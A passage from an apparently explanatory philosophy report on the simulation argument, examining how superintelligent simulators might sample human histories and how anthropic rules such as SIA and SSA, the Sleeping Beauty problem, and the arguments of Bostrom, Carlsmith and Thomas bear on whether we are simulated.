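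A run may also end earlier than the people inside it expect. In *Our Reality*, it ends when humans lose control to a superintelligence or permanently rule one out, and perhaps as soon as they guarantee that they will build one particular kind. Suppose people settle the outcome eight years before the machine arrives. Those who expect the machine in ten years then have only two years until the run ends. If the number of branches doubles every year, the share of simulated time that falls at or before their point in the run rises from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent.

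The simulator has good reasons to stop a run at around this point. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) points out that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a planet-sized computer, so a run needs enormously more computing power once its inhabitants build one. The essay also quotes a calculation about simulations within simulations. If every simulated world runs a million simulations of its own, the sixteenth level contains 10^96 simulations, which is 10,000 times the number of bits that all the particles in our universe could hold. A simulator that knows the true starting conditions has another reason to keep runs short, because errors accumulate over time. *Our Reality* adds that a simulated superintelligence could be dangerous to the host universe, and that other superintelligences might regard simulating a superintelligence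 as a hostile act.

A trader may have to run a history for longer than a simulator that only wants to know its rivals' goals, because whether a machine returns favours may depend on details of its finished program. Once that program exists, the trader could freeze the run and analyse the program without starting it. Tallinn's simulators have to keep the history running past that point, because they want to talk to the superintelligences they find.

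The simulator doesn't have to stop a run when its inhabitants begin to suspect that they are simulated. People in unsimulated histories suspect this too, and the suspicion may affect what they build, so a run that left it out would be less accurate.

### Uneven sampling

A good simulator probably wouldn't branch at regular intervals, because it could spend few runs on histories whose outcome is nearly certain and many on those whose course a small disturbance would change. A commenter on *Our Reality* illustrates this with the example of testing a poker program. Dealing 100,000 starting positions and playing each a hundred times is more efficient than playing a hundred million hands. Many positions come out the same way every time, because the program folds a bad hand whatever the other players do. The tester picks the 10,000 positions whose results vary most, plays each another thousand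 times, and does the same at the next decision.

Suppose 90 per cent of histories are stable and have a 1 per cent chance of ending in a superintelligence that trades, while the other 10 per cent are unstable and have a 50 per cent chance. The simulator gets the most precise estimate from a fixed number of runs by dividing them between the groups in proportion to each group's frequency times the standard deviation of its outcomes. About 36 per cent of the runs then go to unstable histories. Weighting each group's results by its true frequency corrects the estimate for this, but it doesn't change how many people the simulator has placed in unstable histories.

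*Our Reality* applies similar reasoning to whole species. If a species is wise enough to build only machines that share its values, the simulator has less to find out and needs fewer runs than it would for a species that might build almost anything. Civilisations that arise early get more runs, because their machines have longer to expand and a rival is more likely to meet them. A trader with partners in other universes has less reason to favour early civilisations, although it might still do so if an early start gave them more to trade with.

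### What a simulator can learn by sampling

The simulator picks the laws and starting states from its own prior, and everything in a run follows from that choice and from the random numbers it adds, so no run contains information from other universes. A sceptic in the forum debate argues that the simulator therefore learns nothing if it creates minds in the proportions in which it already believes they exist, and misleads itself if it creates them in other proportions.

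The dilemma assumes that the simulator already knows which minds its beliefs imply. But its prior is over physical laws, and it may not know what those laws eventually produce. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the output of a fully specified computation. Only computing or reasoning can remove it. For example, the definition of π determines its millionth digit, but someone who knows the definition still has to calculate that digit.

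Suppose a simulator assigns 70 per cent of foreign universes to laws A and 30 per cent to laws B, and that both kinds produce superintelligences equally often. It runs many histories and finds that 80 per cent of the superintelligences under A return favours, but only 10 per cent of those under B. From these results it can work out that 59 per cent of all superintelligences return favours. If a gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver, that rate makes giving worthwhile.

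However, the simulator can't learn from these runs whether 70 and 30 were the right figures. If the true proportions are reversed, only 31 per cent reciprocate, and a trader who gives loses an average of 0.38 on each unit. Another billion runs weighted 70 to 30 would still yield 59 per cent. So the reply answers the sceptic's claim that sampling teaches nothing, but a trader with an inaccurate prior over laws will still make bad trades.

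The sceptic accepts the point about π but replies that creating a mind to solve such a problem is just a way of calculating the solution, so calling it communication adds nothing. That seems right, and it counts against Tallinn's suggestion that two superintelligences could interact with simulations of each other and be in much the same position as if they were talking. It doesn't affect the argument for sampling, which only requires that the calculation be worth the resources it uses.

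The seriousness of the problem of the prior depends on the kind of multiverse. In Tallinn's multiverse, other regions share a space with the simulator's own, so the simulator can gather evidence about them by studying the background radiation and looking for the process that set the constants of physics. In Alexander's, the prior follows from the theory of the multiverse, and the simulator depends completely on that theory being true.

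A superintelligence might also reduce its logical uncertainty without running histories. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considers building an AI that does what alien AIs would tell it to do if it could ask them. It would find these AIs in its own model of the world and work out their answers simply by thinking about it. In the short story *2,302,554,979 BC; Galactic Core*, a model of the oldest superintelligence in the universe helps negotiate the terms of a surrender. Neither example includes a simulated history of the alien species. But a superintelligence that models a mind directly has to know what kind of mind to model, and it could find that out by sampling histories.

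Bostrom's paper also suggests a way to do without some of this knowledge. Suppose a partner wants only a certain small data file, and the trader has a rough idea of which one. If each file takes no more resources to make than a floppy disk, a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10^24) different ones and expect the right one to be among them. The trader therefore needs sampling mainly for favours that would take too many resources to provide in every version.

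### How much detail a run needs

One commenter on *Our Reality* thinks that simulating the Earth with all its butterflies would be wasteful, just as it would be wasteful for engineers to track every molecule when they simulate a car. With the same resources, a superintelligence could run many orders of magnitude more histories if it simplified them, perhaps leaving out conscious beings, and still predict roughly what kind of AI humans would create.

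Another commenter replies that only the brains need much detail, because they make the decisions. The rest of the world only has to be good enough to convince them. The simulator can leave out a tree's fine structure until someone puts a piece of it under a microscope. If somebody notices a fault, the simulator can edit that person's memory or discard the run.

The same commenter guesses that 10^12 operations a second, or perhaps a hundred times more, would reproduce a brain's decisions well enough. At the lower figure, eight billion brains would take 8 × 10^21 operations a second, or nearly 10^31 over thirty years. Simulating at this level of detail only the ten thousand people with the most influence over AI, and using crude stand-ins for everyone else, would reduce the computation by a factor of 800,000.

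Even without saving resources, a powerful simulator could run a great many Earths. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that captured all the light of a star like the Sun could supply two billion planets like ours. A simulation probably takes more energy than the thing it simulates, which reduces this number, but *Our Reality* gives its simulator the resources of thousands of galaxies.

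The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay guesses that one part in 10,000 of all the experience that advanced civilisations compute belongs to simulations of the past. Only 1 per cent of that would be of planets about to colonise space, because simulators would also study the origin of life, prehistory and the first years after the singularity. This leaves one part in a million, although the essay allows for anything from almost everything to less than one part in 10^15. If the long-term future contains 10^30 times as much experience as the Earth will in the next century or two, there would still be about 10^24 times as much simulated experience of this period as original experience. The essay also considers simulators with unlimited computing power, who might run every possible history once and look up whatever part they needed. They would not need to save computation by branching, and they would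 give the period before the singularity no special emphasis.

Defenders of detailed runs argue that history magnifies small differences. A death in Ghana might affect the mood of someone there who works on AI training, which might change their work and the goals of the finished machine. A simulator that left anyone out could therefore get the wrong result. This is a strong argument if the aim is to reproduce one actual history, but a simulator that only wants a fair sample can draw people's moods from a realistic range and run the history many times. Sensitivity to small differences is then a reason to do more runs, each of which can be fairly crude.

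The crude runs have to get the averages right, which is hard if they start partway through a history. For example, a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a chamber may have since spread out. A simulator could easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks like the gas today, but if it ran that arrangement backwards, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner. It could likewise invent a believable 1990 that no real history leads to, with institutions and habits that don't belong together. To know which versions of 1990 occur, it would have to run at least some histories from much earlier.

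The simulator also needs to check its crude models against detailed runs. A simple model of politics, for example, might work well for most of history but fail when people build their first superintelligence. Suppose a detailed run takes a thousand times as much computation as a crude one, and the simulator has enough computing power for ten billion crude runs. If it uses 1 per cent of that power for detailed runs, it gets 9.9 billion crude histories and 100,000 detailed ones. Even if the crude histories contain no people, the 100,000 detailed ones do.

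*Our Reality* acknowledges that efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers, and that estimating the distribution without any simulations might take even less computation. These possibilities seem to be the most serious threats to premise 5. Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a computer replicating a brain in fine detail would be conscious, but a program that only predicts a brain's decisions might not be. A superintelligence might need to simulate conscious people in only a few detailed histories, to check such a program's accuracy, and could then rely on the program.

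## What counting observers does and does not show

A simulator that wants to learn how superintelligences arise may place most of its simulated people in the last years before one appears, and we seem to live in those years. Our position can look like evidence for such a simulator, because a theory that puts many observers in those years appears to predict that observers will find themselves there.

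In 2012, soon after Tallinn's talk, Stuart Armstrong examined this inference using SIA, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence and position (anthropic reasoning). SIA weights worlds by how many observers in them have exactly your evidence. Armstrong found that it supports the tree much less than it seems to.

### Why knowing our own numbers cancels the correction

Let N be the number of observers who are indistinguishable from you, X any other feature of the world, and P the probabilities you would assign without any anthropic reasoning. Armstrong writes SIA as:

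P_SIA(N = n, X = x) = n · P(N = n, X = x) / Norm

Norm is the expected value of N, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that you know N and want the probability of X. The factor n and the constant Norm appear both above and below the line, so they cancel:

P_SIA(X = x | N = n) = n · P(N = n, X = x) / (n · P(N = n)) = P(X = x | N = n)

Once the number of observers in your position is fixed, SIA makes no difference to your beliefs about the rest of the world.

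Armstrong illustrates this with a population that was 3 in the past. Between past and present it rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability, and the same three outcomes are equally likely between present and future. This gives nine equally likely series. SIA weights each series by its present population, because we live in the present.

| Present population | Possible future populations | SIA probability of each series |
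|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2/27 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3/27 |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4/27 |

Someone who knows only that the past population was 3 should expect a present population of about 3.2, slightly above the trend. Learning that the future population is also 3 doesn't change this estimate. But someone who knows that the present population is 4 should think 3, 4 and 5 equally likely for the future, as they would without SIA.

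If we know only that we are somewhere in a tree with 1, 2, 4 and 8 civilisations at successive stages, we are most likely at the last stage, which holds 8 of the 15. But we already know roughly what stage we have reached. We want to know whether any more stages follow ours, which is a question about the future population in Armstrong's example. For a given number of civilisations like ours, SIA doesn't favour either answer.

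SIA doesn't directly favour large populations either. Armstrong imagines someone who knows they evolved on a planet but not whether it has rings. In this example, life on ringed planets arises independently of life on ringless ones. Before looking up, this person should raise their estimate of how common life is on both kinds of planet. If they then see rings, their estimate for ringed planets stays high and their estimate for ringless planets returns to its original value. Similarly, our existence may support a theory on which a simulator runs many human histories, but it isn't evidence about how many alien histories the simulator runs unless the two numbers are connected.

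### Armstrong's five worlds

Armstrong then compares five worlds. The first is the tree from the talk, with eight civilisations at our stage and none after it. The second adds a further stage to this tree. The third has the same shape as the second but the same total number of civilisations as the first. The other two are linear, with the same number of civilisations at every stage. One has as many civilisations at our stage as the first world, and the other has as many in total.

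The figures below are this report's own and fit those descriptions, except for the eight civilisations at our stage in the first world, which are not this report's own figure. Branches double at each stage, and the smaller tree starts one stage later. The linear histories have five stages, and ours is the fourth. All five worlds have equal prior probabilities.

| World | Earlier stages | Our stage | Later stages | Total | Probability under SIA |
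|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tree ending at our stage | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 25.8% |
| 2. Longer tree | 7 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 25.8% |
| 3. Longer tree, smaller total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 12.9% |
| 4. Linear history | 24 | 8 | 8 | 40 | 25.8% |
| 5. Linear history, smaller total | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 9.7% |

SIA lowers the probability of worlds 3 and 5, which contain fewer civilisations like ours. It leaves the tree that ends with us, the longer tree and the larger linear history in their prior proportions, so any reason to think the first more likely than the other two must come from the prior. A history could be linear because the simulators want to study one course of events thoroughly, or because most people live in real histories that nobody simulates. So SIA doesn't distinguish the tree from an unsimulated world with as many people in our position.

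Armstrong looks for a prior that would favour the tree. Worlds 2 and 4 have larger total populations, so a prior that falls as total population rises, regardless of the world's shape, makes them less likely. SIA makes worlds 3 and 5 less likely, which leaves the tree that ends with us as the most likely.

This isn't quite enough. Suppose superintelligences simulate people only close to the singularity and use statistical methods for everything earlier. Such a world might have eight civilisations at our stage and none before it. SIA gives it the same boost as the tree, but it has fewer civilisations in total, so the new prior favours it even more. Armstrong concludes that we have to assume from the start that such worlds are very unlikely, which he considers reasonable. That assumption looks less reasonable if the simulator wants to save computing power, since computing the early past coarsely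 is one of the most obvious ways to do so. This hardly matters for the larger argument, because people in our position would be simulated whether or not earlier people were.

A more serious problem is that the number of civilisations at our stage is only a stand-in for N. SIA would strongly favour a superintelligence that simulated only human civilisations over one that also simulated many aliens. But a trader needs to simulate aliens, because a fair sample of possible partners includes them, so SIA favours a simulator with a peculiar interest in humans over the trader that the argument describes. In the extreme case, a superintelligence simulates only you, over and over. Armstrong warns that only the very low prior probability of this scenario prevents SIA from making it more likely than everything else.

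If simulating you alone takes one eight-billionth of the computation that simulating everyone on Earth takes, a simulator obsessed with you can make eight billion times as many copies of you. SIA then multiplies the probability that you are in such a simulation by eight billion. A simplicity prior roughly cancels this factor, because picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. The comparison then depends on how likely a superintelligence is to want to spend its resources this way, relative to how likely it is to want to run whole histories. The trade motive helps the argument here, because it gives a superintelligence a reason to run whole histories but no reason to simulate one person endlessly.

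*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* considers which worlds contain the most simulations of people in our position, and so gain the most probability under SIA. Simulations are most numerous when civilisations spread through space often enough to take over a large share of all resources, but beyond that point, how often they spread hardly affects the number. If they already hold 90 per cent of the resources, making them ten times as common can increase the number of simulations by at most a ninth. Our existence therefore somewhat supports premise 1, that superintelligences exist in many universes, but provides very little evidence about how many.

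The essay uses this result against the argument that the "Great Filter" lies ahead of us. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so rare for matter to give rise to a civilisation that others can see from far away. Some people have used SIA to argue that civilisations like ours are common but nearly always fail before they spread. If most people in our position are simulated, however, SIA favours worlds in which many civilisations do spread, because civilisations that spread have the resources to run the simulations. The essay works out what follows from SIA without endorsing it.

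### The same worlds under SSA

Under SSA, the weight given to a world depends on the share of its reference class that is in your position. The following comparison is also this report's own calculation and uses the same five worlds and equal priors. It assumes that every civilisation at our stage has our evidence. The narrow reference class includes only civilisations at our stage, while the broad class includes civilisations at every stage.

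| World | SIA | SSA, narrow class | SSA, broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tree ending at our stage | 25.8% | 20% | 36.6% |
| 2. Longer tree | 25.8% | 20% | 17.7% |
| 3. Longer tree, smaller total | 12.9% | 20% | 18.3% |
| 4. Linear history | 25.8% | 20% | 13.7% |
| 5. Linear history, smaller total | 9.7% | 20% | 13.7% |

With the narrow class, everyone in the class has our evidence in every world, so we learn nothing from our position and the priors don't change. The broad class gives the result we expected from the original intuition, making the tree that ends with us twice as likely as any other, because more than half of its civilisations are at our stage.

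Armstrong's prior also gives this result if it is inversely proportional to total population. SIA multiplies by the number of observers at our stage and the prior divides by the total, which together give the SSA formula with the broad reference class. So a defender of the tree can use SIA with this prior, or SSA with equal priors, and get 36.6 per cent either way.

The broad class still leaves out the minds that live after the singularity, and Tallinn's puzzle depends on including them. If each world also contains 10,000 such minds and we add them to the reference class, the totals become almost equal. SSA then gives the same percentages as SIA to one decimal place and no longer favours the tree. Enlarging the class further doesn't change this. SSA favours the tree only if the reference class includes people at other stages of simulated history but leaves out most of the later minds, and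 it is hard to think of a reason to define the class that way.

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik objects to all such lines because reference classes don't correspond to anything physical. As in Carlsmith's chimpanzee example, two people who agree on every fact about the five worlds can therefore still disagree about which one they are in.

The broad class has a further problem. Suppose a simulator has finished our stage of the tree and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run another. We are in the longer tree if it runs another stage, and otherwise in the tree that ends with us. SSA with the broad class gives a 67 per cent probability that the coin will stop the run, even if the simulator hasn't tossed it yet.

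### Sleeping Beauty and the cost of each rule

The standard test case for these rules has the same difficulty. On Sunday, researchers tell Sleeping Beauty that they will put her to sleep, wake her on Monday, and then give her a potion that makes her forget Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they will also wake her on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" think she should give it 1/3. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, notes that SSA tends to lead to the halfer answer and SIA to the thirder one.

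If someone then tells her that it is Monday, a standard halfer has to raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. But the researchers will wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could put off the toss until Monday afternoon. The halfer would then believe that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. A thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2, the expected probability for a future toss.

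Barlow supports the thirder answer with the principle that two people who share everything they know should agree about the coin. Suppose someone outside the experiment, who knows only that Beauty is awake on Monday, telephones her. The outsider will give heads a probability of 1/2, so after they share what they know, Beauty should too. If she also treats Monday and Tuesday as equally likely given tails, then Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are all equally likely, and heads gets 1/3.

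Armstrong has since argued that every rule has problems once a person is copied. In *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, Beauty keeps her memory. If the coin lands tails, the researchers duplicate her before Monday and put one copy in room 1 and one in room 2. If it lands heads, she wakes alone in room 1. On Tuesday each Beauty learns her room number.

| Rule | Heads on Sunday | Heads on Monday | Heads on Tuesday, in room 1 | Heads on Tuesday, in room 2 |
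|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SSA, with the existing Beauties as the reference class | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

By Tuesday each Beauty knows which copy she is. A Beauty in room 1 knows that exactly one person with her history exists, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Armstrong thinks she should therefore treat the coin as an outsider would and give heads a probability of 1/2. SSA gives 2/3. SIA gives the right answer on Tuesday but fails between Sunday and Monday, because Beauty lowers her probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 even though she knew on Sunday exactly what waking up would be like. Under ordinary probability, nobody can know in advance that evidence will change their mind in a particular direction.

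Tallinn's tree makes copies in much the same way, so SIA's behaviour on Monday matters for people inside it. If the tree's branches double every year, and a linear history starts with the same number of runs, the odds that SIA gives to the tree over the linear history also double every year, even if nothing anyone sees distinguishes the two. Somebody who started at a thousand to one against the tree would reach even odds after about ten years.

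A commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* defends this kind of shift with a pair of bets. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Monday, each existing Beauty is offered a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. If she still gives heads a probability of 1/2, she accepts this bet too. But on tails both copies accept it, so their shared account loses $1 whichever way the coin lands. A Beauty who has moved to 1/3 refuses the second bet and avoids the certain loss. The argument works only if the copies care equally about the shared account, and it concerns what to do rather than what to believe. Armstrong thinks decisions are more fundamental than beliefs.

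The same commenter doubts that the impossibility result counts against SIA at all. On this view, Beauty needs a rule only for working out what the world is like and where in it she may be now. The contradiction arises when she also asks which copy she will become, and perhaps that question has no answer. This seems a fair defence of using SIA to estimate the size of the universe or the result of a coin toss, but it is still strange that the odds double while the evidence stays the same.

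### Infinitely many observers

The examples so far contain finitely many observers, but Alexander's multiverse certainly contains infinitely many, and Tallinn's does too if space is infinite. If two worlds each contain infinitely many people in your position, SIA multiplies the probability of each world by infinity and can't compare them. The share of simulated people among everyone like us is then undefined, because it is one infinite number divided by another.

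SIA favours worlds with more copies of you over worlds with fewer, and a world with infinitely many copies over any world with finitely many. According to Barlow, thirder reasoning with some plausible extensions makes it certain, without any measurement, that the universe is infinite. Armstrong regards this argument as a reason to reject the counting version of SIA, because the argument uses a rule to establish a world in which the rule fails.

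SIA can fail even if no world is infinite. Suppose the possible worlds contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies of you, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of copies, which gives every world a weight of 1. There are infinitely many worlds, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be rescaled into probabilities that sum to 1. This problem can easily arise if we put no upper limit on a simulator's computing power.

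It would also spoil scientific reasoning unrelated to simulations. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* discusses theories on which spacetime has different numbers of dimensions. It is very hard to prove that life is impossible in, say, five dimensions, but physicists can sometimes show that it would be extremely sparse. We would like to count our existence as evidence against such a theory. But in infinite space, even extremely sparse life adds up to infinitely many observers, so a theory with crowded galaxies does not have more of them.

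Tomasik discusses an approach by the statistician Radford Neal, who does without reference classes and updates on the fact that someone with all of your memories exists. This works well in small finite cases. But in a sufficiently large multiverse, such a person would exist under nearly every theory, so the fact doesn't favour any of them over the others.

A natural repair is to use densities instead of totals. In one of Armstrong's later examples, a universe has infinitely many galaxies with two rooms each. If a coin lands heads, one person wakes in room 1 of every galaxy, and if it lands tails, one person wakes in each room. The total number of people is infinite either way, but there are twice as many per galaxy on tails, so it seems reasonable to give tails a probability of 2/3. Armstrong's formula for this replaces the count with 1/Σp², where each p is the probability of being a particular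 type of observer. The formula gives 1 for a single type and 2 for two equally likely types. It never gives an infinite weight if the probabilities are well defined, but somebody has to choose the types.

One can also find the ratio of simulated to unsimulated observers in a finite region and see what it approaches as the region grows. *Anthropics in infinite universes* calls these "SIA-limit questions" and predicts that different ways of taking the limit will agree in most standard situations, though they don't have to. If simulated and unsimulated people alternate along an endless line, counting them in order suggests that half are simulated. But one could also count two simulated people for each unsimulated one, never run out of either, and conclude that two thirds are simulated. The first answer is more natural only because of how the people are arranged in space. One can rely on that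 arrangement in Tallinn's multiverse, whose regions share a space, but Alexander's universes have no distances between them, so there is no growing region in which to count.

*Summary of UDASSA* combines two ideas to weight observers by description length. The "universal distribution" gives each pattern of information the probability that a universal computer will output it when fed a random program. This is a simplicity prior, which halves a pattern's weight for each extra bit in its description. The "absolute self selection assumption" then treats you as a random draw from all observers according to these weights. Since the weights are probabilities for the output of one computer, they can't add up to more than 1, however many observers there are.

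We can apply this to an endless row of identical people by giving each person an address. The first address takes 1 bit, the next two take 3 bits each, the next four take 5 bits each, and so on. The first person then has a weight of 1/2, the next two share 1/4, and the next four share 1/8. The whole infinite row has a weight of 1, so a world no longer automatically outweighs others because it contains infinitely many copies of you.

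Weighting observers by the length of their addresses also makes finite numbers of copies matter much less. If a world contains about a million copies of you and its laws pick out no particular one, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits. Each copy then has about a millionth of the weight that a single copy would have, so together they have the same weight as the single copy. A simulator therefore gains no weight by running our history a million times instead of once, unless the simulation also makes people like us easier to locate. The addresses also need a starting point, and which observers come first in an infinite population depends partly on the choice of universal computer.

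## Whether counting simulations shows that we are simulated

SIA and SSA compare worlds that contain different numbers of observers. The simulation argument also depends on an inference within a single world, that if most of the people like us in that world are simulated, each of us probably is too. Both rules allow this inference, but people dispute who counts as "like us" and how anyone could find out that most such people are simulated.

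### Bostrom's indifference step

In full, Bostrom's formula for the fraction of people like us who are simulated includes not only f, g and N but also H, the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman:

f_sim = fgNH / (fgNH + H)

H cancels, leaving fgN/(fgN + 1), but only if the civilisations that run simulations start out about as large as the ones that don't. In Carlsmith's counterexample, civilisation A has 10 people and later runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each, while civilisation B has a billion people and runs none. Only A becomes posthuman, so f is ½. A wants to simulate its past, so g is 1, and N is 1,000. The formula then gives the share of people who are simulated as 99.8 per cent, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two patches, but Wehr (2017) argues that both contain serious errors and that the corrected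 arguments are much less impressive.

The problem matters less if the simulators are in foreign universes. B never simulates its own past, but a foreign trader may simulate B, because the trader needs to know which histories produce partners. If foreign simulators run A's history and B's history a thousand times each, about 99.9 per cent of the people in each history are simulated.

To get from the fraction to our own case, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

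P(I am simulated | f_sim = x) = x

The principle applies only if we have no information that makes experiences like ours more likely in a brain than in a computer, or the reverse. For example, suppose someone wakes in a room and learns from a truthful sign that God made nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them in identical rooms, and wrote the numbers 1 to 10 on their hands at random. Before looking at their hand, this person should think it 90 per cent likely that they are simulated. If they then see a 3, their estimate should stay the same, because each simulated person was as likely to get that number as the unsimulated one.

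Brian Weatherson, a critic of Bostrom's argument, thinks that there is often no precise probability for a hypothesis about which observer one is. But the argument requires only that someone in the white room shouldn't be confident of being the unsimulated one.

Carlsmith calls a class of observers admissible if, once you know you belong to it, the rest of your evidence doesn't affect how likely you are to be simulated. Suppose you belong to an admissible class and think there is a 20 per cent chance that its simulated members outnumber its unsimulated ones by 999,999 to one. The principle then allows you a probability of at most one in five million that this ratio is right and you are unsimulated.

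However, the limit doesn't show how likely the ratio is, and philosophers' estimates of the chance that we are simulated vary widely. David Chalmers puts it at 25 per cent or more, while Schwitzgebel puts it at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

### Carlsmith's two types of argument

Carlsmith divides simulation arguments into two types. Type 1 arguments start from our ordinary picture of the world, including its estimates of how much computing power advanced civilisations will have. Type 2 arguments start from a prior, the probabilities it would be reasonable to have before seeing anything, and don't rely on estimates of computing power. He thinks Type 2 arguments are better.

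In a Type 1 argument, we picture history as we expect it to go, with billions of people living through the twenty-first century and far more simulated people living through copies of it later. We are then supposed to conclude that we can't tell which of these people we are. But the copies won't be exact. Suppose you are looking at a bookshelf, and no record of its contents survives. The simulations will contain bookshelves, but none with exactly those books. If this picture of history is right, no simulated person sees what you see, so you must be unsimulated.

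This feels like a trick, and Carlsmith agrees that it is a bad way to show that we are unsimulated. But he thinks it does defeat Type 1 arguments, and he supports this with a more extreme case. Suppose humanity passes a law that every simulated person must be a squid with tentacles, and everyone expects future generations to obey it. Someone who believes all this and sees human hands seems to have a good reason to think they are not simulated. This person reasons as you do at the bookshelf. In both cases, the ordinary picture contains a great many simulated people, none of whom see what the observer sees.

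Another of his cases supports the opposite conclusion. A scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with exactly her present experiences. She should worry that she is one of the nine. Now suppose the machine can't copy the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be odd if that removed the worry, but a Type 1 argument can't explain why the worry remains.

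Defenders could say that small differences don't matter as long as we and the simulated people belong to the same broad class, such as people with human experiences. Critics call this selective scepticism, because it requires us to ignore the fact that no simulated person sees our bookshelf while still relying on what we know about how many simulations there will be.

A Type 2 argument gives a reason to think that some simulated person sees our bookshelf. Suppose you learn, before you have seen anything, that the world contains one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that a shelf with a certain set of books is in exactly one of the ten. Nothing about the books suggests which one, so all ten possibilities are equally likely, and in nine of them the shelf is simulated. Seeing the shelf later doesn't favour any of the ten. If you give 5 per cent to the possibility that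 the shelf is in the unsimulated century, you must therefore give at least 45 per cent to the other nine together.

The same reasoning applies to the squids. Humans might simulate squids, but another species might simulate humans and mislead them into thinking that they will simulate squids. Suppose the first arrangement is ten times as probable as any particular version of the second. If each simulating species simulates a thousand planets, we could be on any of the thousand, and so we are still a hundred times as likely to be simulated as not. Type 2 arguments therefore apply far more widely than discussions of ancestor-simulations usually suggest.

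Carlsmith remains wary of them, partly because it is hard to say which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar priors. In a standard philosophical example of this difficulty, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and someone asks how likely it is that the next cube's sides are under half a foot. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with sides under half a foot has faces under a quarter of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Priors over worlds may likewise depend on how the worlds are described.

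He also worries that large numbers can outweigh any evidence. Suppose science has shown simulated minds to be practically impossible, and an asteroid is about to destroy the only planet with life. In a second possible world, someone runs 10^30 simulations of this one. Unless the prior makes the second world at least 10^30 times less probable, people who see this evidence should conclude that they are simulated. Bostrom's principle avoids this conclusion by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers. But SIA has no such restriction, and Carlsmith, who accepts SIA, would find it hard to justify one here.

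The bookshelf objection may be weaker when the simulators are in other universes. Our own descendants are unlikely to reproduce our exact observations, but in a large enough multiverse, some simulated histories match them by chance. The ordinary picture then contains simulated people who see exactly these books, and a Type 1 argument can work. However, this requires an enormous multiverse, and if the multiverse is infinite, the share of our exact copies that are simulated is no longer well defined.

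The worry about similar worlds becomes stronger. "Humans simulate humans" describes a fairly specific kind of world, and it is plausible that a bookshelf is equally likely to be in any of its versions of the twenty-first century. But "some mind, under some laws of physics, simulates some species" barely narrows down the kind of world. A superintelligence that samples fairly helps a little, because it tries to produce each kind of history as often as that kind occurs, but we would still need a prior probability that such a superintelligence exists.

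### Evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics and neuroscience, which we learned in a world that may be simulated. If it is simulated, our physics may not hold in the host universe, so the conclusion that we are simulated seems to undermine the evidence for it.

Bostrom and Chalmers have both replied with a dilemma. In Chalmers's version, if our evidence about computers is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, because that is the most likely explanation. If it isn't, the original argument shows that we are probably in one anyway. The first half is weak, because we could be wrong about how much computing power a mind needs without being simulated. The second half assumes that Bostrom's argument works when the evidence is sound, so it doesn't answer the charge of selective scepticism.

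Bostrom's version divides the cases differently. The conclusion is true if we are simulated, and if we aren't, the evidence is sound and supports the argument. But the second case can't make it more likely that we are simulated, because it assumes that we aren't.

Ancestor-simulations allow a better reply. A civilisation simulating its own past would probably use the physical laws of its own universe, so simulated physicists would be right about the host universe too. This reply doesn't work for simulators in other universes, because they run histories under many different laws. Bostrom notes that the physics of the host universe may or may not resemble ours. The objection is therefore stronger here if the argument relies on our estimates of computing power to infer what the host can do.

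But the argument doesn't depend on those estimates holding in any particular host. It requires only that superintelligences in some universes can build large enough computers, and the simulators can be aliens of any kind. If a simulator picks laws in proportion to how often they occur, our laws are a fair sample. They are then evidence about universes in general, though they may differ from the host's laws. This inference is weak because it relies on the simulator's beliefs about which laws are common, and any mistake in those beliefs would be reflected in our physics.

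The objection also applies to some of the argument's critics. Kipping (2020) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* that physicists who argue that no computer could simulate complex quantum systems are relying on the physics of this world. If we are simulated, the host may not be limited by that physics and may have to compute only what we observe.

### Thomas's expected ratio

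*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024, first a working paper in 2021) avoids the circularity by starting from the assumption that we are unsimulated. On that assumption, our physics is reliable, and we can use it to estimate how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated one. Thomas claims that the expected value of this ratio is high, not that the ratio itself is.

Thomas counts people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth and assumes that there are finitely many of them. If all you know is that you are one of these people and that the ratio is r, the odds that you are simulated are r to one. Thomas proves that the following then holds, provided the rest of your evidence makes no difference:

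odds that I am simulated ≥ expected ratio, assuming I am unsimulated

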